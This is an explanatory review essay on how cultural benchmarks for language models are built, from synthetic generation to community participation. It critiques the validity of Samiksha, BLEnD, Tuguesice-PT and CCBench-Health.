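# Synthetic and Community-Built Cultural Benchmarks: Which Better Captures What Users Need

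## What are cultural benchmarks, and how are they made?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. A cultural benchmark tests how well a model handles the knowledge, norms, language use or values of particular groups of people. Most of the models tested are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train most of them mainly on English text, but people use them in many languages and countries. A high score on an English-language examination therefore does not show how well a model serves someone in Kerala or Lagos.

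Some researchers build cultural benchmarks by generating questions with AI models, translating them by machine, or simulating the people who ask them. Others work with the communities concerned, whose members may write questions, pick topics or judge answers. Critics argue that benchmarks made without these communities miss the problems users have. Working with communities takes more time and money, and the few people who take part may not represent the rest of their community.

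### The parts of a benchmark

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon of interest. In its example, the mathematics test GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the right one.

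A benchmark has four parts: items, scoring criteria, a judge, and an average score. The items are individual questions or prompts. Each has either a reference answer or a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer. The judge, which may be a simple program, a person, or another language model (an "LLM judge"), scores the model's answer against the reference or rubric. The average of these scores is the figure that appears in rankings.

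Rubrics suit questions with no single right answer. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) uses one for Samiksha, a benchmark of health questions from India. Judges give each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for each of clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, for a maximum score of 8. The team chose not to write reference answers, partly because doctors' time is expensive and partly because the right advice depends on who is asking.

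Most benchmarks are simpler than this. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 81% used exact matching for at least part of the scoring, 17% used an LLM judge and 13% used human ratings. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, which makes it hard to know whether a small lead in a ranking is due to chance.

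The average also doesn't show where a model fails. Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items concern one minority community. A model that gets all 50 wrong loses five percentage points, and it can make up the loss by doing slightly better on the other 950.

### What a cultural benchmark adds

Bagheri Nezhad (2026), in *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, reviewed more than 50 papers and concluded that language coverage and cultural competence often diverge. A model may write fluent Arabic and still use Western names and foods where an Arab reader would expect local ones. Translated tests can hide this problem because a question translated from English keeps the original's assumptions about school curricula and common knowledge.

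A cultural benchmark needs items whose answers depend on the group, so its makers have to decide how to define the group. They nearly always use a stand-in. *CULTUREMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 378 papers on culture in language technology, found that 72.8% used language as the main stand-in for culture and 22.2% used a country or region. Both are crude. For example, Hindi speakers differ by region, religion, caste and income, so a benchmark labelled "Hindi" may reflect only some of them.

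Makers also have to decide which part of culture to test. Chakraborty and colleagues distinguish nine abilities, among them factual knowledge, agreement with a group's values, appropriate ways of speaking, translation, and avoidance of harm. Factual knowledge has received the most work, with more than 100 datasets. Bagheri Nezhad discusses a complaint that much of this testing is "trivia-centered" because it reduces culture to static facts, survey answers, and questions without context.

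### Where the material comes from

Of the papers in the CultureMINE survey, 320 contribute datasets, and Chakraborty and colleagues sort their methods of construction into four sources.

- People: crowd workers who submit or label material, native speakers and cultural experts who write or translate it, and specialists such as lawyers or historians who check it.
- Existing texts and images: social media, reviews, Wikipedia, school examinations, children's books and earlier datasets.
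- Social science: questionnaires such as the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions about their values, and theories that sort values into dimensions.
- Synthetic generation: machine translation, and questions, scenarios or images that an AI model produces.

Most cultural benchmarks are made in one of two ways. In the first, researchers start from a cultural source, such as a local website or a collection of books, and ask people to turn it into questions or to label and check it. In the second, a language model produces much of the content by expanding a small set of human examples or drafting new material from a theory or an existing text, and people often verify the result.

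Both lines of work combine machines, documents and people, and the survey found that datasets rarely rely on a single method. They most often draw on native speakers or cultural experts, cultural reference works, synthetic generation and web data. They rarely use value surveys or social-science theories, which Chakraborty and colleagues interpret as a preference for convenience over conceptual rigour. Their survey mainly covers one archive of computational linguistics papers, so work published elsewhere may differ. But the wider review by Bean and colleagues found a similar pattern, with only about a third of its 445 benchmarks taking items from a single source.

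Most benchmarks lie somewhere between "synthetic" and "participatory". Even Samiksha, which is near the participatory end, tried LLM judges alongside human ones. A dataset that a model drafted and native speakers corrected is harder to place. Its position depends largely on whether the speakers could only correct errors or could also say that the questions were the wrong ones to ask.

### Degrees of participation

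The least demanding way to involve local people is to have them check what someone else has made. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) suggests this for rubrics written by a language model. If community members find that the rubric differs substantially from their own understanding, the researchers have a reason to involve them more deeply.

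Local people may instead write the items, usually on topics that the researchers have set. They have more influence when they choose the topics and the scoring criteria. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), community members first define how they would like AI-made images to portray them, then help to design the metric. Most earlier work of this kind involved communities only in the dataset. Communities have the most influence when they govern how the finished material is used. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a catalogue of 131 participatory AI projects, lists the usual signs of such control: licensing terms, data access committees, and rules on consent and redaction.

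A published scale makes similar distinctions for AI design in general. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, drew on nine traditions of participation, from workplace design to democratic theory, and arrived at four modes:

- consult: people state preferences, for example by ranking options;
- include: they deliberate about options that others have defined;
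- collaborate: they help to create the options;
- own: they shape the process itself and decide its outcome.

Consultation, collaboration and ownership apply only loosely to benchmarks. Checking items is close to consultation, choosing criteria is close to collaboration, and governing use is close to ownership. Writing items is harder to place, because someone can write hundreds of questions without having a say in what the test is about.

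Delgado and colleagues applied their scale to 80 research papers that described their own work as participatory. Most of the projects only consulted people. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80, just eight projects let participants shape the system's scope and purpose, and three involved them throughout. The label "participatory" is therefore weak evidence that anyone outside the research team decided anything. (Delgado and colleagues do not claim that every project should aim for ownership.)

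Crowdsourcing means paying or inviting many people to do small tasks that someone else has defined. Hamna and colleagues write that a company such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk usually recruits the workers, sets the terms and decides what counts as an acceptable submission. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) call this "participation as work". They distinguish it from consultation and from long-term partnership, which they call "participation as justice". They also warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation presents people's labour or brief consultation as though it had shared power with them. Mushkani counts people as participants only if they influence decisions, so supplying data or testing a product is not enough.

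How much the distinction between crowdsourcing and participation matters depends on why one wants participation. Delgado and colleagues separate an instrumental motive (participation gives better results) from a normative one (affected people ought to have a say). Crowdsourcing clearly falls short on the normative view, but it can still improve results, since a paid writer in Kannada brings in phrases and worries that a distant researcher would not think of. However, the writer cannot add a topic that the brief left out.

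### User need and two kinds of validity

A user need is something a person is trying to get done with an AI system, including what makes an answer usable in their circumstances. For example, health organisations told Hamna and colleagues that community health workers tended to want short answers, while patients and carers preferred longer, more reassuring ones. An answer that suited one group would therefore serve the other badly, even though the medical facts were the same.

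Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures, so it depends on that claim as well as on the questions. A thousand correct questions about Indian festivals may be a valid test of knowledge about festivals, but they would be poor evidence that a model "works for Indian users". About 53% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with some evidence of construct validity.

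Ecological validity is the degree to which test conditions resemble the conditions of real use. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, divide it into three parts: the content that goes into the model, the task the model performs, and the context of the interaction. A cultural benchmark can be realistic in one part but not another. For example, it might take real questions from Indian patients (realistic content) and turn them into multiple choice (an unrealistic task).

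A system's benchmark score can depend on how testers access it, which is easy to overlook. Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts to seven systems through both the ordinary chat window and the programming interface (API) that researchers normally use for testing. Across nine benchmarks, accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between two successive versions of the model. The benchmarks covered general ability, social bias, flattery and factual reliability, so the size of the gap on cultural items is still unknown.

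*A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) separates the realism of content into substance and style, because a generated question can raise a plausible problem in words no user would choose, or sound natural while misrepresenting what people ask about. The framework measures both against example prompts that stand in for real users, so poor examples lead to poor measurements.

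### One question in three forms

The question "I have low BP. Can I fast for Shivratri?" comes from Samiksha. BP is blood pressure, and Shivratri is a Hindu festival in honour of the god Shiva, when many people fast. Hamna and colleagues drafted the question after interviews with five Indian health organisations, as an example for the local people they paid to write queries. It was not typed by a patient. A benchmark could represent the need behind it in at least three forms.

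A trivia item might ask which god Hindus honour on Shivratri and offer four names. Such items are easy to write and score, so researchers can produce them for hundreds of festivals and compare models across countries. A wrong answer reveals a gap in the model's knowledge. But a model can name Shiva and still give dangerous fasting advice to someone with low blood pressure, so a right answer is very weak evidence that it can meet a user's need. The format is also poorly suited to customs that vary. Some families take no water during a fast and others allow fruit and milk, so an item about "the" rules of the fast would mark some correct answers wrong.

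Using a simulated patient puts the health problem back into the test. Researchers write a persona, a profile of an imagined user, such as a 45-year-old woman who has low blood pressure, takes a daily tablet and does not want to disappoint her mother-in-law. One language model plays her while the model under test replies. The conversation can show whether the chatbot asks what kind of fast she means and whether she has fainted before, and whether it keeps giving safe advice when she objects. Researchers can also change her age, illness or language and run the test again. The test cannot show whether women in her position would ask a chatbot this question, or what they would leave out, because the simulated patient's knowledge and worries come only from the profile and the model.

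A query from a local user would look much like the original, probably in Hindi or Kannada and perhaps with a detail that no outsider would invent. One of Samiksha's paid writers asked how to keep diabetes in check without medication, because they did not feel like taking it. Such a query shows what a person from the community thinks is worth asking, how they word it, and how much context they leave the chatbot to work out. A single query does not show how common the problem is or what the person would say next. It also does not include a correct answer, which someone with medical knowledge must still provide.

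A person asked to write a question for a benchmark may produce one they would not have asked unprompted. Hamna and colleagues noticed that an example about snakebite led to several queries about rat bites, and that queries written on request tended to be less urgent than the problems people face in practice.

Cultural accuracy, local authorship and user need therefore do not always go together. The Shivratri question plausibly reflects a need, although researchers wrote it. Conversely, Samiksha's coordinators had to steer their local writers away from textbook-style questions, such as one asking for two key practices that keep a mother healthy during pregnancy. An Indian author could write that question and get every fact right, but a pregnant woman with a worry would be unlikely to put it that way.

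## Why might benchmarks made without communities miss what users need?

The argument that benchmarks made without communities miss users' needs has four steps:

1. The people who choose a benchmark's tasks draw on their own experience of what is useful.
2. Different groups need different things from an AI system and have different ideas of a good answer.
3. Outsiders therefore leave out some of a group's needs, and give others too much or too little weight.
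4. Members of the group know what they need, so involving them corrects the mistake.

Cha and colleagues (2025) make this case in a position paper, *Culture is Everywhere*. They want researchers to examine the cultural assumptions behind every choice in a test, including tests that nobody labels as cultural. They rely on examples and other researchers' findings, and acknowledge that they offer no empirical evaluation of their own. Some steps in their argument are much better supported than others.

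### How the makers' experience shapes a test

Oh and colleagues argue that the standard tasks in language technology come mostly from English-speaking, Western settings. They write that testing whether a model can tell favourable beer reviews from unfavourable ones, a form of sentiment analysis, is irrelevant in places that prohibit alcohol. Summarising long news articles may matter less where news is already brief. Mainstream tests also often overlook help with polishing English, which millions of non-native speakers need. The beer example seems weak, because a model that can recognise a negative review of beer can probably recognise a negative review of tea too. The example of polishing English is stronger because a whole task is missing from the tests.

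The best-measured support comes from MMLU, a widely used English test of general knowledge in 57 subjects that developers often translate to test models in other languages. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 people review a sample of 2,850 questions, 50 from each subject, and mark those that required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. At least three people reviewed each question, and by majority vote, 28% of the questions required such knowledge. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the culture labels, and North America and Europe for 84.9% of the region labels.

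Oh and colleagues cite the finding that 28% of the sampled MMLU questions are culturally sensitive to show that a supposedly neutral test can depend heavily on cultural knowledge. The finding is good evidence for this, with some qualifications. More than half of the culturally sensitive questions needed only geographic knowledge, and the proportion of questions that were culturally sensitive ranged from 68% in the humanities to about 3% in science and mathematics. Singh and colleagues also ranked 14 models on different parts of the sample. Compared with the ranking on the whole sample, the culturally sensitive questions produced an average of 5.7 changes of rank, and the remaining questions produced 3.4. Some of that gap would arise anyway, because the remaining questions make up 72% of the sample and so largely determine its ranking. The study shows whose knowledge MMLU tests, but Singh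 and colleagues did not ask anyone what they needed from a model.

Scoring rules can have the same bias. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) searched 11 well-known English benchmarks for spellings, dates, times and units that vary between countries. American forms made up 62% to 94% of the matches, depending on the benchmark. They then rewrote correct answers to DROP, a reading-comprehension test, with a different spelling, date or time format. The official exact-match score fell from 100% to 33%, though the size of the fall is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 36 to 92 points). A model could therefore lose marks for writing a date the way an Indian or British reader would expect.

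Even a single contributor can skew what a benchmark covers. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) audited SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of 4,326 short factual questions, each supposed to have one indisputable answer. They found 128 questions about Colombia and traced 117 of them, all asking when a municipality was founded, to one contributor. Founding dates in Colombia thus make up 2.7% of a general test of factual accuracy. Counting questions by country therefore makes SimpleQA's coverage of the Global South look better than it is, since without Colombia only 5.4% of the questions concern the Global South. The one-answer rule narrows the content further. The official founding date of the Colombian town of Sonsón suits the format, but the history of the place before that date does not.

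The rest of the audit is less persuasive. Zahra and colleagues worked from culturally responsive evaluation, a tradition in the evaluation of public programmes that asks whose knowledge and values an assessment represents. They scored every SimpleQA question from 0 to 2 on each of six faults:

- a Western point of reference;
- reliance on English-language archives;
- insistence on a single truth;
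- a focus on individuals over groups;
- absence or colonial framing of the Global South;
- exclusion of oral and community knowledge.

They used the same method to score 600 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on pairs of chatbot answers. English prompts made up 76% of that sample. SimpleQA averaged 1.78 out of 12, and 55% of its questions scored the minimum of 1. Every question received that point for relying on English archives. The abstract states that all the questions require such archives, but on the team's scale a score of 1 means that alternatives exist.

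The scale also has reliability problems. When two people scored 52 questions by hand, their agreement on two of the six faults was worse than chance, even after they tried to reconcile their differences. Zahra and colleagues wrote 50 questions for comparison, which averaged 0.64, but they designed these to show that low scores were possible, so the comparison shows little else. SimpleQA and Chatbot Arena are also general tests, so the audit cannot show whether cultural benchmarks have the same faults.

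### Whether needs and good answers differ between groups

What counts as a good answer differs between languages, and Korean is the clearest example. Korean grammar marks social rank, so speakers have to choose a level of formality whenever they address someone. Oh and colleagues point out that a chatbot that opens with a casual Korean version of "Good question!" can be grammatically correct but awkward, because the phrase follows English conversational habits. They quote a user on a Korean forum who had thought of ChatGPT as an assistant and felt a little offended when it began to reply in informal speech. Korean emails to a superior also often open with a remark about the season or the weather. A benchmark that checks only the facts in an answer would not detect the wrong level of formality or the lack of such an opening.

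A Korean speaker would notice the wrong speech level at once, whereas a researcher who speaks no Korean might never think to test for it. Oh and colleagues call such things "unknown unknowns": tasks, habits of conversation and concerns that matter within a culture but are invisible from outside. Better translation or more careful fact-checking would not solve this problem, because part of it is that outsiders don't know which questions to ask.

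People from different countries also judge quality differently, which affects scores. Oh and colleagues cite research in which Chinese and Japanese respondents preferred the middle of a satisfaction scale while Americans readily gave high marks. The same rating may therefore reflect different levels of satisfaction. In another study they cite, annotators from the US, the UK, Australia, Singapore and South Africa disagreed substantially about what counted as hate speech, although all were judging English.

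There is less evidence that groups want help with different tasks, but there is some. *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?* (Al Kautsar, Susanto et al., 2025) analysed responses from 811 speakers of 70 Indonesian languages, who rated the importance of six technologies. On a scale from 0 to 1, information retrieval scored highest (0.86), translation second (0.77) and digital assistants last (0.66). The paper contrasts this with an earlier survey of 327 German dialect speakers, who placed a higher priority on assistants that understood dialect than on translation. Preferences even differed between speakers of three Javanese dialects.

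These results suggest that developers should not assume that different communities, or even all speakers of one language, share the same priorities. However, Al Kautsar and colleagues recruited respondents through their professional networks, and more than a third of the respondents had a graduate degree. All six technologies also scored fairly high, so the ranking reflects differences in degree.

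Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues (2025), in *Attention to Non-Adopters*, compared people who regularly used chatbots with people who rarely or never did. They surveyed 230 Americans and interviewed 23 non-users. Non-users were more than four times as likely as users to include physical tasks among their three most important, and 60% more likely to choose caregiving. Users gave more weight to creative work, reading and writing, and navigating technology, all of which are common subjects of research. Zhou and colleagues suggest this may be "me-search", in which researchers favour the needs of people like themselves.

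This is some of the more direct evidence for the argument because it compares what people want with what researchers study. But the groups differ in their chatbot use, not their nationality or language, and the comparison relies on a reading of the research literature rather than a count. Chatbot use has also grown a great deal since 2025, so non-users then may not resemble non-users today.

### Trivia, countries and the case of BLEnD

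AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, examined cultural benchmarks directly. They picked 20 by hand and sorted them by how the makers had treated culture:

- as knowledge, meaning facts and traditions that someone can recall;
- as preference, meaning shared values and attitudes;
- as dynamics, meaning behaviour that depends on the situation and the audience;
- as bias, meaning stereotypes about a group.

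AlKhamissi and colleagues found that most prominent benchmarks relied on knowledge and preference. Anthropologists, by contrast, tend to study culture as something people do, argue about and change. AlKhamissi and colleagues also identify six recurring faults and mark which benchmarks have them in a table of 21 entries, although the text gives the number as 20.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Entries marked, of 21 |
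|---|---|---|
| Platform bias | Online sources over-represent Western, urban and digitally literate people | 20 |
| Annotators as representatives | A few people stand in for a whole culture | 16 |
| Moral simplification | Survey scales replace moral reasoning | 7 |
| Countries as cultures | National borders stand in for cultural ones | 6 |
| Assumed consensus | The majority's answer becomes the correct one | 6 |
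| Missing context | Questions omit the history and setting that give a norm its meaning | 4 |

The marks depend on judgement, and the text and table do not always match. For example, AlKhamissi and colleagues criticise BBQ, a test of social bias, for removing context, but do not mark it for that fault in the table. The sample is also too small and selective to show how common the faults are across the field. They present their work as an interpretive study and do not claim statistical coverage. They also say they did not assess how cultural benchmarks affect people's use of AI systems. Their analysis therefore explains how a benchmark can simplify a culture, but does not establish which needs it misses as a result.

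*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) suggests that benchmarks written by local people may have these faults too. It was designed to test everyday knowledge that rarely appears on Wikipedia, such as what people eat at birthdays. Native annotators from 16 countries and regions, at least two from each, wrote the questions under guidelines that told them to avoid stereotypes. Usually five local people then answered each question. AlKhamissi and colleagues still flag BLEnD for platform bias, for treating countries as cultures and for relying on a few annotators, although they also praise its breadth and its use of community knowledge.

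Much of this comes from how the team organised the work. Researchers set the six categories (food, sports, family, education, holidays and leisure, and work life). They then removed any question that could apply to only one country and turned the rest into templates such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?", replacing "your country" with the name of each place. This let them ask the same 500 questions everywhere and compare the results. Models averaged 79% on questions about the United States in English and 12% on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic. But the filter also removed the questions most particular to one place.

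The questions also fit local needs poorly. An Ethiopian parent already knows what Ethiopian children eat, and is more likely to ask a chatbot how to pack a cheap lunch for a child who refuses most foods. Knowing the common snacks would help the chatbot answer, but, as with the trivia item about Shivratri, naming them correctly is weak evidence that it can help with the lunch.

Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, also object to test questions that name the country. They argue that people do not begin their questions to a chatbot with "in Spain", so the name supplies context that a real user would leave out. They add that questions about what people "usually" do invite clichés, and that swapping country names produces absurd items, such as one about the main Thanksgiving dish in China.

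Tuguesice-PT is a set of 327 questions built to test the effect of naming the country. Nine Portuguese-speaking students wrote the candidate questions from a Portuguese point of view, without mentioning Portugal. The researchers also made a Portuguese version of part of BLEnD, with 232 questions. They ran several models on both sets, first with the question alone and then with an instruction to assume a Portuguese cultural context.

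Telling Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to assume a Portuguese setting raised its accuracy on Tuguesice-PT from 36% to 78%. On the BLEnD version, accuracy stayed at about 55%. The model could evidently produce many of the Portuguese answers but did not default to a Portuguese setting without the instruction. The BLEnD questions did not reveal this failure because they already named the country. Tuguesice-PT also separated models better. A 70-billion-parameter model tuned for Portuguese scored 14 percentage points higher than its untuned counterpart on Tuguesice-PT, but less than 2 points higher on the BLEnD version.

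Initial scores on Tuguesice-PT are low partly because the guidelines encouraged writers to choose questions that chatbots got wrong. A chatbot that knew the user's location might also do better than it did on the test. More importantly, each question still has one short, factual answer, such as the name of the finance minister during the COVID-19 pandemic. Branco and colleagues made the wording more realistic, but a Portuguese user might have little reason to ask many of these questions.

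A benchmark's authorship and its format can each, separately, make it miss what users need. Local people can write trivia about whole countries if they are instructed to. Outside researchers could write open-ended questions about practical problems, though they might choose the wrong problems.

### The step that researchers seldom measure

The weakest part of the argument is the inference that a benchmark misses users' needs because outsiders wrote it. A convincing test would compare benchmarks that have the same subject, format and budget but different authors, and check each against an independent record of what users are trying to do. Neither Oh and colleagues nor AlKhamissi and colleagues attempt this. Without such a test, critics can show that a benchmark is narrow, but not how much of the narrowness comes from who made it.

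Benchmark documentation makes the check harder. Nayeem and Rafiei distinguish "source users", whose content and judgements go into a test, from "target users", whose needs the scores are meant to reflect. They examined the documentation of 16 resources (the 11 text benchmarks and five collections of captioned images). All 16 described where their content came from and mentioned intended users or settings, but none supported the claims about intended users or settings with data or procedures that a reader could inspect. These are general resources, so specialised cultural benchmarks may do better. Still, a developer checking whether the scores applied to, say, nurses in rural Kenya would find little evidence in the documentation.

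Research on stuttering suggests a way to measure the gap between benchmarks and users' needs. In *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*, Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026) reviewed research papers on stuttered speech, surveyed 70 stakeholders, including adults who stutter and speech-language pathologists, and identified where the research diverged from the needs those people described. People who stutter are not a cultural group in the usual sense, but the same method would work for cultural benchmarks. Researchers could ask Kannada speakers what they want from a chatbot, classify the questions in existing Kannada benchmarks, and count the needs that no question covers.

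Such a study could also weaken the case for participation. If a survey reveals the missing needs, an outside team could use the results to write better questions without giving the community any control. The argument's best-supported conclusion is that benchmark makers need information about users. Participation is one way to get it, and perhaps the best way to discover problems that survey writers would not think to ask about. Surveys, interviews and records of use can also supply some of it, though records of use have their own bias because public chat logs over-represent English speakers and Western users. The normative case for participation does not depend on how useful it is as a source of information.

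### Whether participation must begin with the choice of task

Defenders of participation can reply to the example of BLEnD that its local writers filled in categories researchers had already chosen, so they had no opportunity to correct the researchers' view of what mattered. Oh and colleagues want the people affected to help define tasks, criteria and standards, which they say goes "beyond simply diversifying annotators". They also favour "thick evaluation", which judges answers by richer, socially grounded criteria. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* similarly does not count rating work as participation if researchers defined the dimensions that people rate.

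The reply is plausible, because people can reveal an unexpected need only if the brief leaves room for one. With authority over the task, BLEnD's writers might have kept the questions that applied only to their own country, or asked for something other than short facts. But scores would be harder to compare across countries. If Ethiopian and Korean groups each chose their own tasks, a lower score for Ethiopia might mean that models served Ethiopians worse, or that the Ethiopian group had set harder tasks.

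The reply could make the argument impossible to test, though. If a community-built benchmark missed important needs, its defenders could always say that participation had begun too late. To avoid this, they would have to say in advance how much community control is enough and which overlooked needs it should reveal.

Giving communities early control would not guarantee good coverage either. Hamna and colleagues recorded different preferences for health workers and patients. Both groups could belong to the same community, and each might overlook what the other needs. BLEnD's language experts were mostly academics fluent in English, as Myung and colleagues acknowledge. Branco and colleagues relied on students aged 19 to 25, and older people in rural Portugal might find some of the students' choices as unfamiliar as a researcher's.

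## How do synthetic cultural benchmarks work, and what do their checks show?

### Why researchers generate tests

Synthetic tests are attractive mainly for their scale. *CultureSynth* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents 19,360 generated questions with answers in seven languages. The paper argues that collecting such questions by hand takes a lot of labour and money, and still cannot guarantee that a test covers a culture's main topics. Generated training data can be far larger. *UPDESH* (Chitale, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) contains 9.5 million examples in English and 13 Indian languages, too many for people to check by hand.

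Generated items are usually cheap, but a complicated simulation may not be. CCBench-Health, a test with simulated patients, reports that it required substantial computing, time and money.

Privacy is another reason. A chatbot's advice may depend on what a patient told it last month, and few patients would agree to publish those conversations. Researchers can publish a simulated patient's conversations without exposing anyone.

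Generation also gives researchers control. They can simulate two patients who differ only in whether they fast, without the many other differences found between real patients. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) similarly used a model to write 12,702 questions about 559 articles, with up to four per article at each of six comprehension levels, so that the levels could be compared fairly. The study also kept 10,389 questions that people had already written about the articles, because those came from real reading and teaching.

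### How CCBench-Health works

People from the same country follow different customs, and they rarely explain their background to a chatbot. Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026), in *CCBENCH*, wanted to know whether a model could pick up a user's customs from earlier conversations without assuming that everyone from a culture is alike. They built CCBench-Health in five steps:

1. **Norms.** They began with health profiles from Mosaica, a knowledge base whose experts spend months interviewing and working with communities. A language model condensed the profiles of six cultures (Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese) into 95 norms and linked each norm to one or more values. The researchers checked the results by hand.
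2. **Personas.** They created ten personas for each culture and randomly decided which of the culture's values each persona held.
3. **Conversations.** OpenAI's GPT-5.2 generated 18 conversations between each persona and a chatbot. Fifteen began with a line from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and three with a health or lifestyle question. A persona could mention halal food, or say "yes" to mean only "I'm listening", but could not name their culture.
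4. **Questions.** They took 52 questions from two online health forums. Pairing every question with every persona gave 3,120 test cases.
5. **Scoring.** For each norm that a persona followed or avoided, GPT-5.2 wrote a recommendation for how an answer should take it into account. It then judged which recommendations each answer satisfied.

Mosaica's experts consulted communities about the norms, but community members did not choose the questions or decide what a good answer would contain.

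### From values to scores

Each persona has a score of +1 for each value they hold and −1 for each value they reject. The average score over the values linked to a norm determines whether the persona follows it. For example, the Vietnamese norm of describing mental distress through physical symptoms such as headaches is linked to stoicism, saving face, and modesty. A persona who holds the first two values but rejects modesty has an average of (1 + 1 − 1) / 3 = 1/3. A positive average means "follow", a negative average means "avoid", and zero means "neutral". The benchmark does not score neutral norms.

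This method improves on tests that treat a culture as uniform because it lets personas from one culture differ, but it is crude. It treats an average of 1/3 the same as an average of 1, so a weak preference becomes a firm one. A norm linked to two values is neutral whenever the persona holds only one of them, which should happen about half the time. All 19 Māori norms are linked to two values, and the average Māori persona is neutral on 10 of them, so those 10 drop out of the scoring. Random assignment also cannot show how common any combination of values is among real patients.

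The follow rate is how often answers suit the norms that personas follow, and the avoid rate is how often they suit the norms that personas avoid. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either rate is low:

score = 2 × follow rate × avoid rate / (follow rate + avoid rate)

With the conversation history, GPT-5.2 had a follow rate of .065 and an avoid rate of .517. Its score was therefore 2 × .065 × .517 / .582, or about .115. An ordinary average would have been .291. The table gives GPT-5.2's results with different amounts of information.

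| What GPT-5.2 received | Follow rate | Avoid rate | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The health question only | .035 | .473 | .036 |
| The question and past conversations | .065 | .517 | .115 |
| The same, with instructions to look for cultural cues | .103 | .525 | .172 |
| The question and a list of the persona's norms | .222 | .509 | .309 |

GPT-5.2's first reported score does not fit the formula, which gives about .065. The other four models' first-row scores are also lower than their rates imply. GPT-5.2's score therefore less than doubled when it received the conversations, although the reported figures suggest it tripled.

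The highest score in any setting was .318, which Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved with the list of norms. All five models now have successors, and there seem to be no published CCBench-Health scores for them. The results are therefore better evidence of how the benchmark behaves than of how current chatbots perform.

### What the CCBench-Health checks cover

The avoid rate is weak evidence that a model has understood the persona, because an answer that ignores culture can satisfy a recommendation to leave a custom out. GPT-5.2 reached .473 with no information about the persona, and providing the conversations raised the rate by only .044. Varadarajan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and attribute the models' apparent resistance to stereotypes mainly to default answers that contain few cultural details.

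The follow rate is more informative, and it was low even when GPT-5.2 received the norms directly. This may be partly because an answer must accommodate every norm a persona follows to get full marks, and the average Chinese persona follows 7.8. Someone asking about a rash might not want a reply that also covers family elders, herbal remedies and warm food. Each culture also has its own list of norms, which makes scores harder to compare across cultures. The low average score for Afghan personas (.088) might reflect both norms that are harder to work into an answer and models that know less about Afghans.

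The choice of questions makes the problem worse. Varadarajan and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-5.2 classified as relevant to over 90% of the norms. This makes the test demanding, but it does not show that the questions are common. An ordinary question seems unlikely to meet that standard, since the Chinese list alone includes avoiding appointments on dates with a 4 in them, reluctance to donate organs, and describing pain as "discomfort". The forum questions came from real people, but the selection favoured those that suited the test, and there is no sign that people from the six cultures asked them.

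Two annotators checked a sample of the generated conversations. They agreed every time on whether a persona followed or avoided a norm, and GPT-5.2's labels matched theirs 79% and 88% of the time.

The check on scoring was weaker. On 50 answers, the two annotators agreed with each other 74% of the time, and GPT-5.2 agreed with one 64% of the time and with the other 62%. Varadarajan and colleagues call the scoring a robust proxy for human judgement. That seems too generous, because two judges who each passed 29% of recommendations at random, about the rate at which GPT-5.2's own answers passed, would agree 59% of the time. The paper reports no agreement figure corrected for chance for this step.

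GPT-5.2 also wrote the conversations, selected the questions, wrote the recommendations and judged the answers, even though it was one of the models being tested. It did not win every comparison, so there is no clear evidence that it favoured itself. But if GPT-5.2 is wrong about what, say, a Nepali patient wants, the error could affect every stage without any of these checks detecting it. None of the checks involved asking people from the six cultures whether they would want the recommended advice, and the score does not measure whether the advice is medically sound.

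### Whether simulated users behave like real ones

Researchers can test a simulation by giving real people the same task. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lost in Simulation* using τ-Bench, in which a customer asks an AI agent to carry out jobs such as returning an order. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups. Each person completed four of 18 tasks in English, with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers then compared the agent's success rate with human customers to its rate when a language model played the customer.

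They sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty and averaged the gap between the two success rates. Among people aged 18 to 34, the gap was 13.0 percentage points for white Americans who spoke standard American English, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians, and 18.9 for both Indians and Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The simulated customers were also more polite and asked more questions than the real ones. Replacing one simulating model with another changed the same agent's success rate by as much as 9 points.

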